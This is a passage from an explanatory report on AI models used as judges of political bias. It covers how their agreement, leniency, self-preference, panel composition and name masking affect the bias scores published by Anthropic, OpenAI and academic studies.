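Comparing figures from different cards is risky. The July card warns that results for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates", and it describes the judge only as "a Claude grader". Sunkavalli found that severity shifted with every change of model version, so a rise between cards could come from a more lenient judge. Comparing two models within one card is safer. Anthropic could make the cards comparable by having the old and new judges score the same stored answers.

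### What 92% agreement is worth

To check its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 grade the six chatbots' answers to a sample of 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders had agreed on only 85% in what Anthropic calls a similar evaluation. Anthropic concluded that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

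Much of that agreement would happen by chance, because most pairs are even-handed. The six scores in the table average 89.5%. If two judges each called 89.5% of pairs even-handed at random, both would say "even" for 0.895² = 80.1% of pairs and both would say "uneven" for 0.105² = 1.1%. They would agree on about 81% of pairs without reading a word. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would then be

(0.92 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.57

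This is an approximation, because the sample may contain a different share of even-handed pairs, and the two judges may rate different shares as even-handed. Anthropic's technical notes give the actual kappas as 0.55 for GPT-5 (the only judge from another company) and 0.76 for Opus 4.1.

A kappa of this size means that the judges often disagree about which pairs are uneven. Among 1,000 pairs, each judge would flag 105 as uneven. With 92% agreement, both would flag the same 65, and each would flag another 40 that the other passed. GPT-5 would thus confirm only about 62% of the pairs that Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Chatbots scoring 95% and 89% for even-handedness differ only in the share of their pairs that are flagged.

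The human figure of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs the humans called even. Their kappa was about 0.20 if they called 89.5% of pairs even, but 0.70 if they called half of them even, which is higher than the kappa between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. The technical notes acknowledge the imbalance and recommend the human figure as the better comparison, but that works only if the human evaluation was equally unbalanced. Even if the AI judges were more consistent than people, that wouldn't make them more accurate. In the hate speech study, nine models agreed closely with each other on the question where they agreed least with people.

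Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different judges gave the chatbots. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus 4.1's and 0.86 with GPT-5's. These correlations are based on only six chatbots, and one of them, Llama 4, scored far below the rest. In the main results, Llama 4 accounts for 79% of the variance.

Such a correlation proves little. A hypothetical second judge could also give Llama 4 66% but reverse the order of the other five models, with GPT-5 at 97%, Sonnet 4.5 at 96%, Opus 4.1 at 95%, Grok 4 at 94% and Gemini at 89%. The two judges would disagree about the order of every pair among those five, but their scores would still have a correlation of 0.90.

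For opposing perspectives, part of the agreement comes from how Anthropic set the threshold for Claude's probabilities. GPT-5 doesn't provide probabilities, so Anthropic chose the threshold that made the two judges agree most, which was 0.1 instead of 0.5. This suggests that GPT-5 marked many more answers as heavily hedged than Claude did, and that the published percentages would have been higher with GPT-5 as the judge.

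### Two readings of one rubric

According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude as judges was largest for Llama 4, so staff read the answers themselves. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do the task, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude marked such pairs as uneven, which explains some of the disagreement.

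Suppose a chatbot writes a full essay in favour of a higher inheritance tax but, when asked for the essay against it, replies that the issue is complex and people disagree. An AI judge may pass this pair if its rubric requires a civil, useful reply to both users, but will fail it if the rubric requires equally good essays. Running the judge again won't settle which criterion is right, so the people who write the rubric have to choose.

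The same thing happened when other researchers reused the rubric. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to test 11 models in 16 languages, after first comparing three possible judges on 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed, so Gemini flagged five times as many pairs as not even-handed. Their kappa was 0.28, but these figures imply that they agreed on about 88% of pairs, which on its own would make the two judges look interchangeable.

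In most of the disagreements, Gemini rated the chatbot as more helpful to one side and GPT-5.4-mini did not. Amayuelas and colleagues read 12 of these pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11. In several, the chatbot had listed the arguments a user wanted and then rebutted each one. Twelve pairs is a small sample, and the rubric supports both readings. In their version, the judge must compare evidence and persuasiveness but choose from three options that mention only whether the chatbot helps or declines.

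The third judge, Cohere's Command-A, seems to have applied the refusal scale in reverse, since its refusal scores correlated negatively with those of both other judges (−0.35 and −0.49). Reversing the scores could correct such an error once someone notices it.

The three judges agreed much better about where the problems were, finding the most uneven pairs on the same topics. Gemini rated only 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. When it flagged a pair as uneven, the better answer was 11.5 times as likely to support the position in question (environmental policies, for example) as to oppose it. A preference shared by the judges could produce this pattern too. But Amayuelas and colleagues also checked refusals by hand, without relying on an AI judge, and found that the models had refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as for it.

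### OpenAI's test scores one answer at a time

A month before Anthropic published its test, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described one without paired answers. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged from either side. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, gives each answer a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

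- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

When a judge grades an answer without a second one for comparison, its severity directly affects the score. OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, provide a partial baseline. Even these score above zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric, so other scores need to be compared with theirs rather than with zero.

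This affects the main result, that GPT-5 models score about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Suppose the score fell from 0.10 to 0.07 and the reference answers score 0.04. The excess over the reference answers would have fallen by 50%, from 0.06 to 0.03. If a stricter judge had scored every answer 0.05 higher, the same improvement would have been a 20% reduction, from 0.15 to 0.12.

OpenAI also found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. The models may be more easily swayed from the left, but the judge may also detect left-wing slant more readily. Or the liberal prompts may be more provocative, since one example mentions children dying at the border while its conservative counterpart mentions an invasion. Scores for single answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

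Finally, OpenAI applied the judge to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code, and OpenAI says the low figure partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. If one response in 1,000 dealt with such a question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the responses to those questions.

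### When a developer's model grades itself

Both companies used their own models to grade their own models. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article about OpenAI's test, argues that GPT-5's judgments of bias also need checking because it learned from texts that express opinions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that most of that model's system card is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

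Anthropic replies that it used more than one judge. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 gave broadly similar results, and Anthropic has published the prompts and judges' instructions so that anyone can repeat the test with another model. It concedes that other judges might give different scores. Axios pointed out that Claude also scored slightly below Gemini and Grok on Anthropic's own measure.

This reply is only partly convincing. Opus 4.1 is another Claude model, so GPT-5 is the only outside check. Coming third doesn't rule out favouritism either, because a neutral judge might have given Claude 90%. Anthropic also trains its models towards a particular idea of political balance, and a judge with the same training may give higher scores to answers that fit that idea, whichever model wrote them.

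Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own model's answers higher than its general leniency and the quality of the answers would explain. In what looks like a strong case, Amayuelas and colleagues found that Command-A called its own answers even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did on average. General leniency could explain some of this difference, but Command-A's overall rate of even-handed verdicts was no higher than GPT-5.4-mini's 97.2%, so it was at most 5.7 points above the average of the other two judges. If Command-A was equally lenient towards all models, leniency would account for less than half of the 12.9 points. For Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was less than half a point.

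### Four judges and their own models

The best way to separate self-preference from leniency is to have every judge score every model. Phan and colleagues did this with 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to praise and criticise both subjects in each pair, and the judges used a list of 38 techniques to look for differences in tone and framing. Higher percentage scores mean more consistent treatment of the two sides.

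| Model being judged | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 33.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 37.5 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 42.1 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 36.5 |

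These percentages are far lower than those in Anthropic's test because the rubric is much stricter. Phan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on Anthropic's pairs, and it scored 90%.

Claude was a more lenient judge than Gemini overall, with an average score of 42.1 compared with 31.6. Claude gave its own answers 44.8, while Gemini gave them 33.1, but this gap seems to reflect leniency more than favouritism, because Claude also gave Gemini's answers 44.4.

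To find self-preference, we can work out the score each judge would give if only its leniency and the model's average mattered. The average of the whole table is 36.5. Claude as a judge is 5.6 points above it, and Claude as a chatbot is 2.1 points above it, so the expected score is 36.5 + 5.6 + 2.1 = 44.2. The actual score is 44.8, which leaves 0.6 points. This is the same calculation as the interaction between judge and leaning in the facet model, except that it uses percentage points instead of logits. Here are the remainders for the whole table, with each judge's score for its own model on the diagonal:

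| Model being judged | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −3.6 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.6 | −1.1 | +2.9 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.3 | −0.4 | +1.3 | −0.5 |

The diagonal values are small next to the 10-point spread in leniency. The largest remainder in the table is Gemini's harshness towards GPT-5.5, where the judge is not grading its own model. This harshness also inflates Gemini's apparent preference for itself, because the remainders in each column add up to zero. Without GPT-5.5's answers, that preference falls from 2.9 to 1.7 points.

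The averages show much the same pattern. The judges gave their own models 37.6 and other models 36.1, a difference of 1.5 points. Phan and colleagues don't give margins of error for these scores, so a difference of a point or two could be noise.

The same four judges also scored how helpful the answers were. DeepSeek scored its own answers 3.4 points higher than expected, while the other three scored their own within a point of what was expected. The judges' leniency differed by 16 points. Self-preference can be a problem, as Command-A shows, but a buyer comparing scores from two companies should worry about leniency first.

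The remainders can also change the order of the models. Among the six frontier models in the full table, GPT-5.5 came third under three of the judges and last under Gemini. Phan and colleagues write that the ranking was the same under every judge. This is true of first place, which always went to a small model they had trained to treat both sides consistently, but not of the full ranking.

As in the facet model, the remainders can't reveal a political preference that all four judges share.

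## Panels of judges with different political leanings

If one AI judge favours left-leaning answers, adding a judge that favours right-leaning ones might cancel the bias. Researchers built panels on this idea in three studies, but chose the judges differently. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, chose judges by the political leanings of the judges' own answers. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, sought judges with different developers, countries and documented leanings. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, used one judge each from China, the EU and the US.

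| Panel | Judges | How the scores are combined | Judges from a company whose model is under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khetan and Khetan | Grok 4.1 (most right-leaning), GPT-4.1-mini (most left-leaning), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (central) | Average | All three |
| Vlahos and colleagues | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 | Pooled, with a constant for each judge | Grok |
| Chalkidis | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Majority vote | None |

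### A balanced text that scored +15.5

Khetan and Khetan had eight models role-play 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over surveillance cameras. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five treated as left-leaning (such as egalitarianism) and five as right-leaning (such as deference to authority). The weighted scores added up to a total between −100 (entirely right-leaning) and +100 (entirely left-leaning).

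To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan gave them three control texts. The clearly left-leaning text scored +50.1 on average, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one +15.5. The balanced text's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so even judges with opposite opinions rated it as left-leaning by almost the same amount. A panel with mixed opinions can therefore share a bias that averaging its scores doesn't remove.

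Subtracting 15.5 from every score puts the balanced text at 0, the left-leaning one at 34.6 and the right-leaning one at −77.8. This corrects the zero point but not the size of the units on either side of it. The right-leaning text was 12 points further from zero than the left-leaning one before the correction and is 43 points further afterwards.

Khetan and Khetan conclude that the judges strongly penalise right-leaning responses, but the score measures how far a text leans, not how good it is, and they used only one text for each side. If the right-leaning text was more extreme, the judges were correct to place it further out. If the two texts were equally extreme, the judges stretch the right half of the scale to 2.25 times the length of the left half, and a correction would have to multiply the scores as well as subtract from them. Three scores are too few to tell which explanation is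 right. Using several texts for each side might settle it, provided that readers from both sides had first matched them for extremity.

The balanced text may also have scored +15.5 because of the rubric. One of the left-leaning traits is "nuanced pragmatism", which includes weighing competing values, and one of the right-leaning traits is "moral certainty". Suppose a balanced text gets 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 6 for moral certainty and a middling 10 for everything else. With the benchmark's weights, its total is +11, even if the judge has no bias.

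The explanation for the +15.5 offset affects how Grok's score should be read. Seven of the eight models leaned significantly left, while Grok's average of −7.8 was too close to zero to count as a lean. If +15.5 is the true centre, Grok is at −23.3, more than three standard errors to the right, and the other seven are still on the left. But if the offset comes from rewarding nuance, it shouldn't be subtracted from Grok's score, because Grok's answers were blunt and didn't earn that reward. Grok's scores for moral certainty and nuanced pragmatism already account for 7.7 points of its −17.8 total in the paper's breakdown by trait.

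### What "39% biased" means

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written entirely by xAI's model Grok. Vlahos and colleagues compared its articles on 1,394 members of government with Wikipedia's articles on the same people. Each judge rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor", with "fully neutral" in the middle. These are the shares of articles that each judge did not consider neutral:

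| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 65% | 19.5 |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 30% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 21% | 13% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Average | 39% | 30% | 9.2 |

All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. But the headline figure of 39% is the average of four very different rates. Replacing Claude with a second judge like DeepSeek would have lowered it to 22%, and replacing DeepSeek with a second judge like Claude would have raised it to 56%. A "percentage biased" therefore depends on the panel as much as on the encyclopedia, so percentages from different panels aren't comparable.

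The judges rarely contradicted each other about individual articles either. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, but their ratings were within one point of each other for 88%. The second figure is high partly because "neutral" is one point away from a mild bias in either direction. DeepSeek, for example, calls 87% of articles neutral, so it can seldom disagree with the other judges about direction.

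Strictness doesn't explain all the differences in the table. If the judges differed only in strictness, the gap between the two encyclopedias would be the same for each judge in logits. Instead, it is 1.09 for Claude, 0.53 for Mistral, 0.49 for DeepSeek and 0.20 for Grok. Grok's gap may be the smallest because it is lenient with its own writing, or because it distinguishes less sharply between texts in general.

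Vlahos and colleagues argue that because Grok rates its own encyclopedia, Grokipedia, as less neutral than Wikipedia, the bias must be in the articles rather than in the raters. Grok's rating is good evidence against simple favouritism, but it doesn't rule out something that affects all four judges, which the panel couldn't detect. For example, earlier studies found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's, and a longer article gives every judge more sentences to object to. The prompt also took its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers removed the definition for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the result. They did not compare the ratings with human ones.

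The audit also examined which politicians each encyclopedia favours, using experts' ratings of their parties' positions. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia to those with liberal views on LGBT rights and immigration. The statistical model gives each judge its own constant to allow for differences in strictness, but it assumes that a politician's ideology affects all four judges' judgements in the same way. It therefore can't test whether ideology affects the judges differently, which is the comparison a politically mixed panel is most useful for. Adding a term for each combination of judge and ideology, like the φ in the facet model, would show whether one judge produces most of the result.

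### Judges from China, the EU and the US

Chalkidis asked GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 about three policy issues and three wars. A panel of AI judges placed each answer on a five-point scale between two opposing positions, such as pro-Russia and pro-Ukraine. Chalkidis chose judges from three regulatory environments because a judge's own leanings may affect its labels. He uses this regulatory diversity as a proxy for political diversity, but says it isn't guaranteed to work.

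The three judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 for answers to one type of prompt and 0.82 for the other. Agreement was lowest on the war in Ukraine (0.60 and 0.72), and DeepSeek, the Chinese model, differed most from the other two. Political differences seem to explain this, but limited variation in the answers may also have lowered alpha. With the first type of prompt, GPT's answers about the war leaned towards Ukraine on average in every setting.

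DeepSeek's labels for GPT's answers differed from the panel's by an average of 0.07 on a scale from −2 to +2. On Ukraine, they were 0.04 closer to Russia's side. These figures somewhat understate the difference, because DeepSeek's vote is one of the three that determine the panel's label. Even so, the choice of judge mattered less than the way the questions were written. For supposedly neutral questions, replacing stock templates with more natural prompts changed GPT's estimated leaning by an average of 0.42.

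Chalkidis checked the judges only against each other. Their agreement shows that judges from three jurisdictions apply the scale similarly, but people might apply it differently.

### What averaging can remove

As with Pilkington's pairs of lecturers, averaging reduces only the part of each judge's bias that the others don't share.

Suppose a panel has m judges. Each judge's bias has a variance of s², and the biases of any two judges have a correlation of r. The shared part then has a variance of rs² and each judge's own part a variance of (1 − r)s². Averaging divides only the second by m:

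panel variance = rs² + (1 − r)s²/m = s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m

This table gives the panel's variance as a multiple of s²:

| Correlation between judges' biases | 1 judge | 3 judges | 12 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.6, a typical bias of 0.5 logits falls to 0.43 with three judges and 0.40 with twelve. The formula also assumes the biases average zero over all the judges one might have picked. If most available models lean the same way, that shared lean adds to the remaining bias, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

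A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for the strongest models, at least for errors on questions with an accepted answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general collection of response pairs and 0.60 on one about safety. A panel of m judges with average correlation r is equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a lower correlation, 0.21, but were still equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

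Choosing judges from different developers did little to make their errors more independent. Across six frontier judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for models from the same one. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Despite this greater independence, the mixed panel's majority vote was correct for only 91.5% of pairs on the general collection, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

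In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found much the same with older models. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

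Panels can still be useful despite these results. Kohli's panel was correct on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%) but well above the average judge (67.5%). Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge. Someone grading political essays doesn't have them, and using a panel at least avoids the risk of relying on the worst judge alone.

The correlations may also differ for political bias. In both studies, an error is a departure from a reference label, and Kohli's labels came from the majority of 100 people. Models may make the same mistakes on hard items without sharing a preference for left-leaning answers, or they may share that preference more strongly than they share other errors. Testing this would require many judges to score the same matched left-leaning and right-leaning answers, and the three political panels don't provide that evidence.

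### Mean, median or majority vote

Suppose three judges give the inheritance tax answer 8, 8 and 5. The mean is 7 and the median is 8. The median is better if the third judge is strict with every answer, because the low score doesn't affect it, but if the third judge is the only one that detected a wrong figure, using the median discards the most accurate score.

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't change the result. This makes most sense when judges answer yes-or-no questions, where the median is the majority vote. Using the mean instead of the median would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on the two criteria that depend most on professional judgment.

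When a panel has one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one central judge, and their scores line up with their politics, the median or majority vote always matches the central judge. Replacing the other two with more extreme judges would not change the result, so it depends on which model is chosen as the central judge. The mean uses all three scores, but the left and right biases cancel only if they are equally large.

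Neither method can fix errors that most judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of graded answers. On 83 items where a specialised scoring model was confidently wrong, the median of three language models matched its wrong answer on 82.

More elaborate methods give some judges more weight. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that a plain average ignores that some judges are noisier than others, and proposes estimating each judge's reliability while combining the scores. Like estimating discrimination, this could wrongly discount a judge that disagrees for good reasons. Kohli found that even weights based on the correct answers closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that helped in one test and did harm in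 another. Hossain and colleagues compared several voting rules and found that none was always best. They recommend using about 100 items with trusted labels to choose one.

Severity-adjusted scores, usually from a facet model, make little difference to the ranking by average score if every judge scores every answer, but they matter when different answers go to different judges. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, simulated rankings of 30 models and found that allowing for the judges' biases helped most when the comparisons were unevenly distributed. In those cases, plain averages remained much less accurate than the adjusted scores even with the largest samples.

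### Why the disagreement should be published

A single combined score hides how much the judges disagreed. For the encyclopedias, reporting only "39%" for Grokipedia would leave out that the judges' figures ranged from 16% to 85% of its articles, and that all four gave it a higher figure than Wikipedia. Including these details shows readers which finding depends on the panel. A person should also read the answers that divide the judges. Chalkidis excluded the 2% to 3% of responses without a majority, which hardly affects an average, but those responses could show where the scale or the judges fail.

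Disagreement among AI judges gives only a lower limit on the uncertainty, because the judges can agree on one reading of a rubric when people don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges scored 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. For one question, the rubric didn't cover answers that reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

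None of the 26 AI judges consistently scored like the third examiner, and 22, including large and small models from many companies, scored in or near the range of the other two. Three leading judges agreed with each other more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 across all 15 answers compared with 0.36. By that measure the AI panel looks better, but it lacked a reading that a qualified examiner held. This result comes from one examiner and a few answers, so it doesn't show how often AI panels miss a minority view. But in general, if developers select judges for their agreement with the average human score, they will tend to reject any judge that shares the minority's view.

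### Designing a panel

A panel for political answers should use crossed judging, in which every judge scores every answer from both sides, so that analysts can check whether any judge is harsher with one side than the other judges are. Analysts should base margins of error on the number of answers, not the number of votes. In one comparison by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. The difference was statistically significant when the votes were treated as independent (z = 2.03), but not when each pair was treated as one observation (z = 1.52). Vlahos and colleagues handled this correctly by grouping the ratings of each politician.

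Every judge should also score control texts from each side. One text per side is too few, as the +50.1 and −62.3 results show. The set should include mild and strong texts from both sides, and both blunt and nuanced ones, so that researchers can separate a text's style from its politics. The same texts can help to choose the judges. A pair of judges with opposite errors on the controls is more useful than a pair with different opinions. At a correlation of 0.6, money for nine more judges would be better spent on more controls.

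Finally, no judge should come from the same family as a model under test, since it may favour that family's answers. Chalkidis could follow this rule easily with only two models to test. The rule is harder to follow when the test includes models from every major developer. *DLawBench* removes a judge only when its own company's model is being scored, and averages the scores of the remaining two. But then a different panel scores each company's model, so the judges' strictness affects the ranking again.

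The scores for consistent treatment of both sides from Phan and colleagues' four-judge comparison show how large this effect can be. The first column of numbers uses all four judges, the second leaves out each model's own judge, and the third also adjusts for the severity of the remaining judges:

| Model being judged | All four judges | Own judge left out | Own judge left out, adjusted for severity |
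|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.3 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9 | 40.6 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.3 | 33.1 | 32.8 |

Excluding each model's own judge increases Gemini's lead over Claude from 1.3 points to 4.1. Most of that lead comes from the change of panel, because Claude loses the most lenient judge and Gemini loses the strictest. After the adjustment for severity, the two models are 0.2 points apart.

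## Hiding countries and sources from the judge

Control texts can expose a shared bias only if readers from both sides agree on how good or how extreme the texts are. Researchers can avoid relying on that agreement by running an experiment in which they give a judge the same text twice and change or hide only a cue, such as the name of a country or an author. Every other term in the facet model is the same both times and cancels out, leaving only φ, the extra severity that comes with the cue. The test needs only one judge and works even if every available judge has the same bias. Wang and Song used this method on hate speech, changing only the group that a sentence mentioned.

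### Swapping the countries

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to international conflicts. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 short scenarios about war crimes, genocide, aggression and similar violations. In one, Russia's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. A second version swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. Both versions are set in a town called Eastville in 2028, so the scenario can't match a real event in the models' training data.

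Seven open-weight models answered both versions. Depending on the prompt, they had to classify the act under international law, rate how serious it was, defend the aggressor or argue for the target. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then read each pair of answers and scored how inconsistent they were on five dimensions:

- Framing: is the language loaded for one country and neutral for the other?
- Severity: does the same harm sound equally serious? (This has nothing to do with the judge's own severity.)
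- Argument: do both sides get arguments of equal depth?
- Normative reasoning: do the same legal standards apply?
- Attribution: does the answer assign responsibility in the same way?

Each dimension gets a score from 0 for no inconsistency to 3 for a significant one, such as different legal conclusions from identical facts. The total runs from 0 to 15. Claude scored every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the two scores were averaged. Averaging was sensible because Claude gave the same total in both orders for only 44% of pairs.

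The contested pairs name countries in conflict or political tension. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the test also has control pairs. Half of these name invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and half name real countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany.

| Model | Contested pairs | Control pairs | Difference | Contested pairs without rejected premises |
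|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.95 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 3.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 4.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 3.27 |

All seven models were less consistent about contested countries, but most of each total was unrelated to the countries. Abboud and colleagues also ran a comparison that kept the countries the same and changed only the opening words, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". On the contested scenarios, the resulting pairs of answers still scored 2.54, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped. About two thirds of the score was therefore ordinary variation between answers, so quoting 3.78 alone would greatly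 overstate the bias.

The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which a model rejected the premise, for example by objecting that the events never happened. Qwen3.5-122B did this for only one of the two countries in 22% of contested pairs. A model trained on accounts of the real conflict may treat one version as plausible and the reverse as absurd. Users still get unequal treatment, but the remedy is to teach the model to accept a hypothetical case rather than to remove a preference for one country. When Qwen3.5-122B was instructed to assume that all the facts were accurate, its score fell by about a point.

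### Hiding the names from the judge

Swapping the countries tests the seven models, but the judge also sees the names and may be biased itself. If it treated "security operation" as a fair description of one country's attack but as a euphemism for another's, it could find an inconsistency where there was none, or miss a real one.

As a first check, Abboud and colleagues had GLM-4.7, a judge from another model family, rescore every pair. It gave all seven models higher scores, by 1.5 to 2.2 points, but ranked them in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Its scores supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. The order of the models therefore seems fairly reliable, while the scores depend on the judge. This check can't rule out a prejudice that both judges share.

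The researchers masked the countries in 1,050 pairs of answers by replacing their names with "Country X" and "Country Y". They also replaced the names of nationalities, capitals, leaders and well-known places. With only the country names removed, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in 45% of the pairs about active conflicts. Full masking reduced this to 10%. Claude also identified both countries in 10% of these pairs, and in another 11% it named the right two countries but in the wrong roles. So when Claude recognised the conflict, it did no better than chance at telling which side was which, and a judge needs to know that to take sides.

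With the names hidden, Claude's scores for contested pairs fell by an average of 0.25 points out of 15. Its scores for invented countries, which have no real identity to hide, fell by 0.05, probably because of the placeholder wording. The remaining 0.20 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.29) are the effect of knowing the countries. For GLM-4.7 the effect was 0.13. Rescoring unmasked pairs did not change their average score. The difference between contested and control pairs averages 1.14 points across the seven models, so the judge's knowledge of the countries accounts for less than a fifth of it. This is good evidence that the unequal treatment is mostly in the answers.

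The total measures only how unequal the treatment is, not which country it favours. Claude also recorded which country came out better in each pair, and these verdicts changed more than the total did. The table gives the number of pairs whose answers favoured the first country, out of all pairs that favoured either one. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Countries | Names visible | Names hidden |
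|---|---|---|
| Israel over Iran | 27 of 31 | 18 of 28 |
| Israel over Palestine | 22 of 32 | 10 of 28 |
| United States over China | 26 of 33 | 15 of 28 |
| South Korea over North Korea | 26 of 31 | 20 of 31 |
| Ukraine over Russia | 31 of 38 | 23 of 32 |
| China over Taiwan | 23 of 33 | 20 of 23 |

The result for Israel and Palestine reversed when the names were hidden. The counts are small, and Abboud and colleagues already treat the direction for this pair as unreliable, because a differently worded prompt to the judge gave the opposite result. But hiding the names also moved the results for 11 of 24 countries towards balance. Claude may have had preconceptions about these countries, or it may have needed their names to judge accurately, for instance to recognise that an answer had misdescribed a country's legal status. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The claim that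 models are less consistent about contested countries holds up well when the names are hidden, but the claim that they favour Israel or the United States depends partly on the judge seeing the names.

### Fifty pairs, half of them disputed

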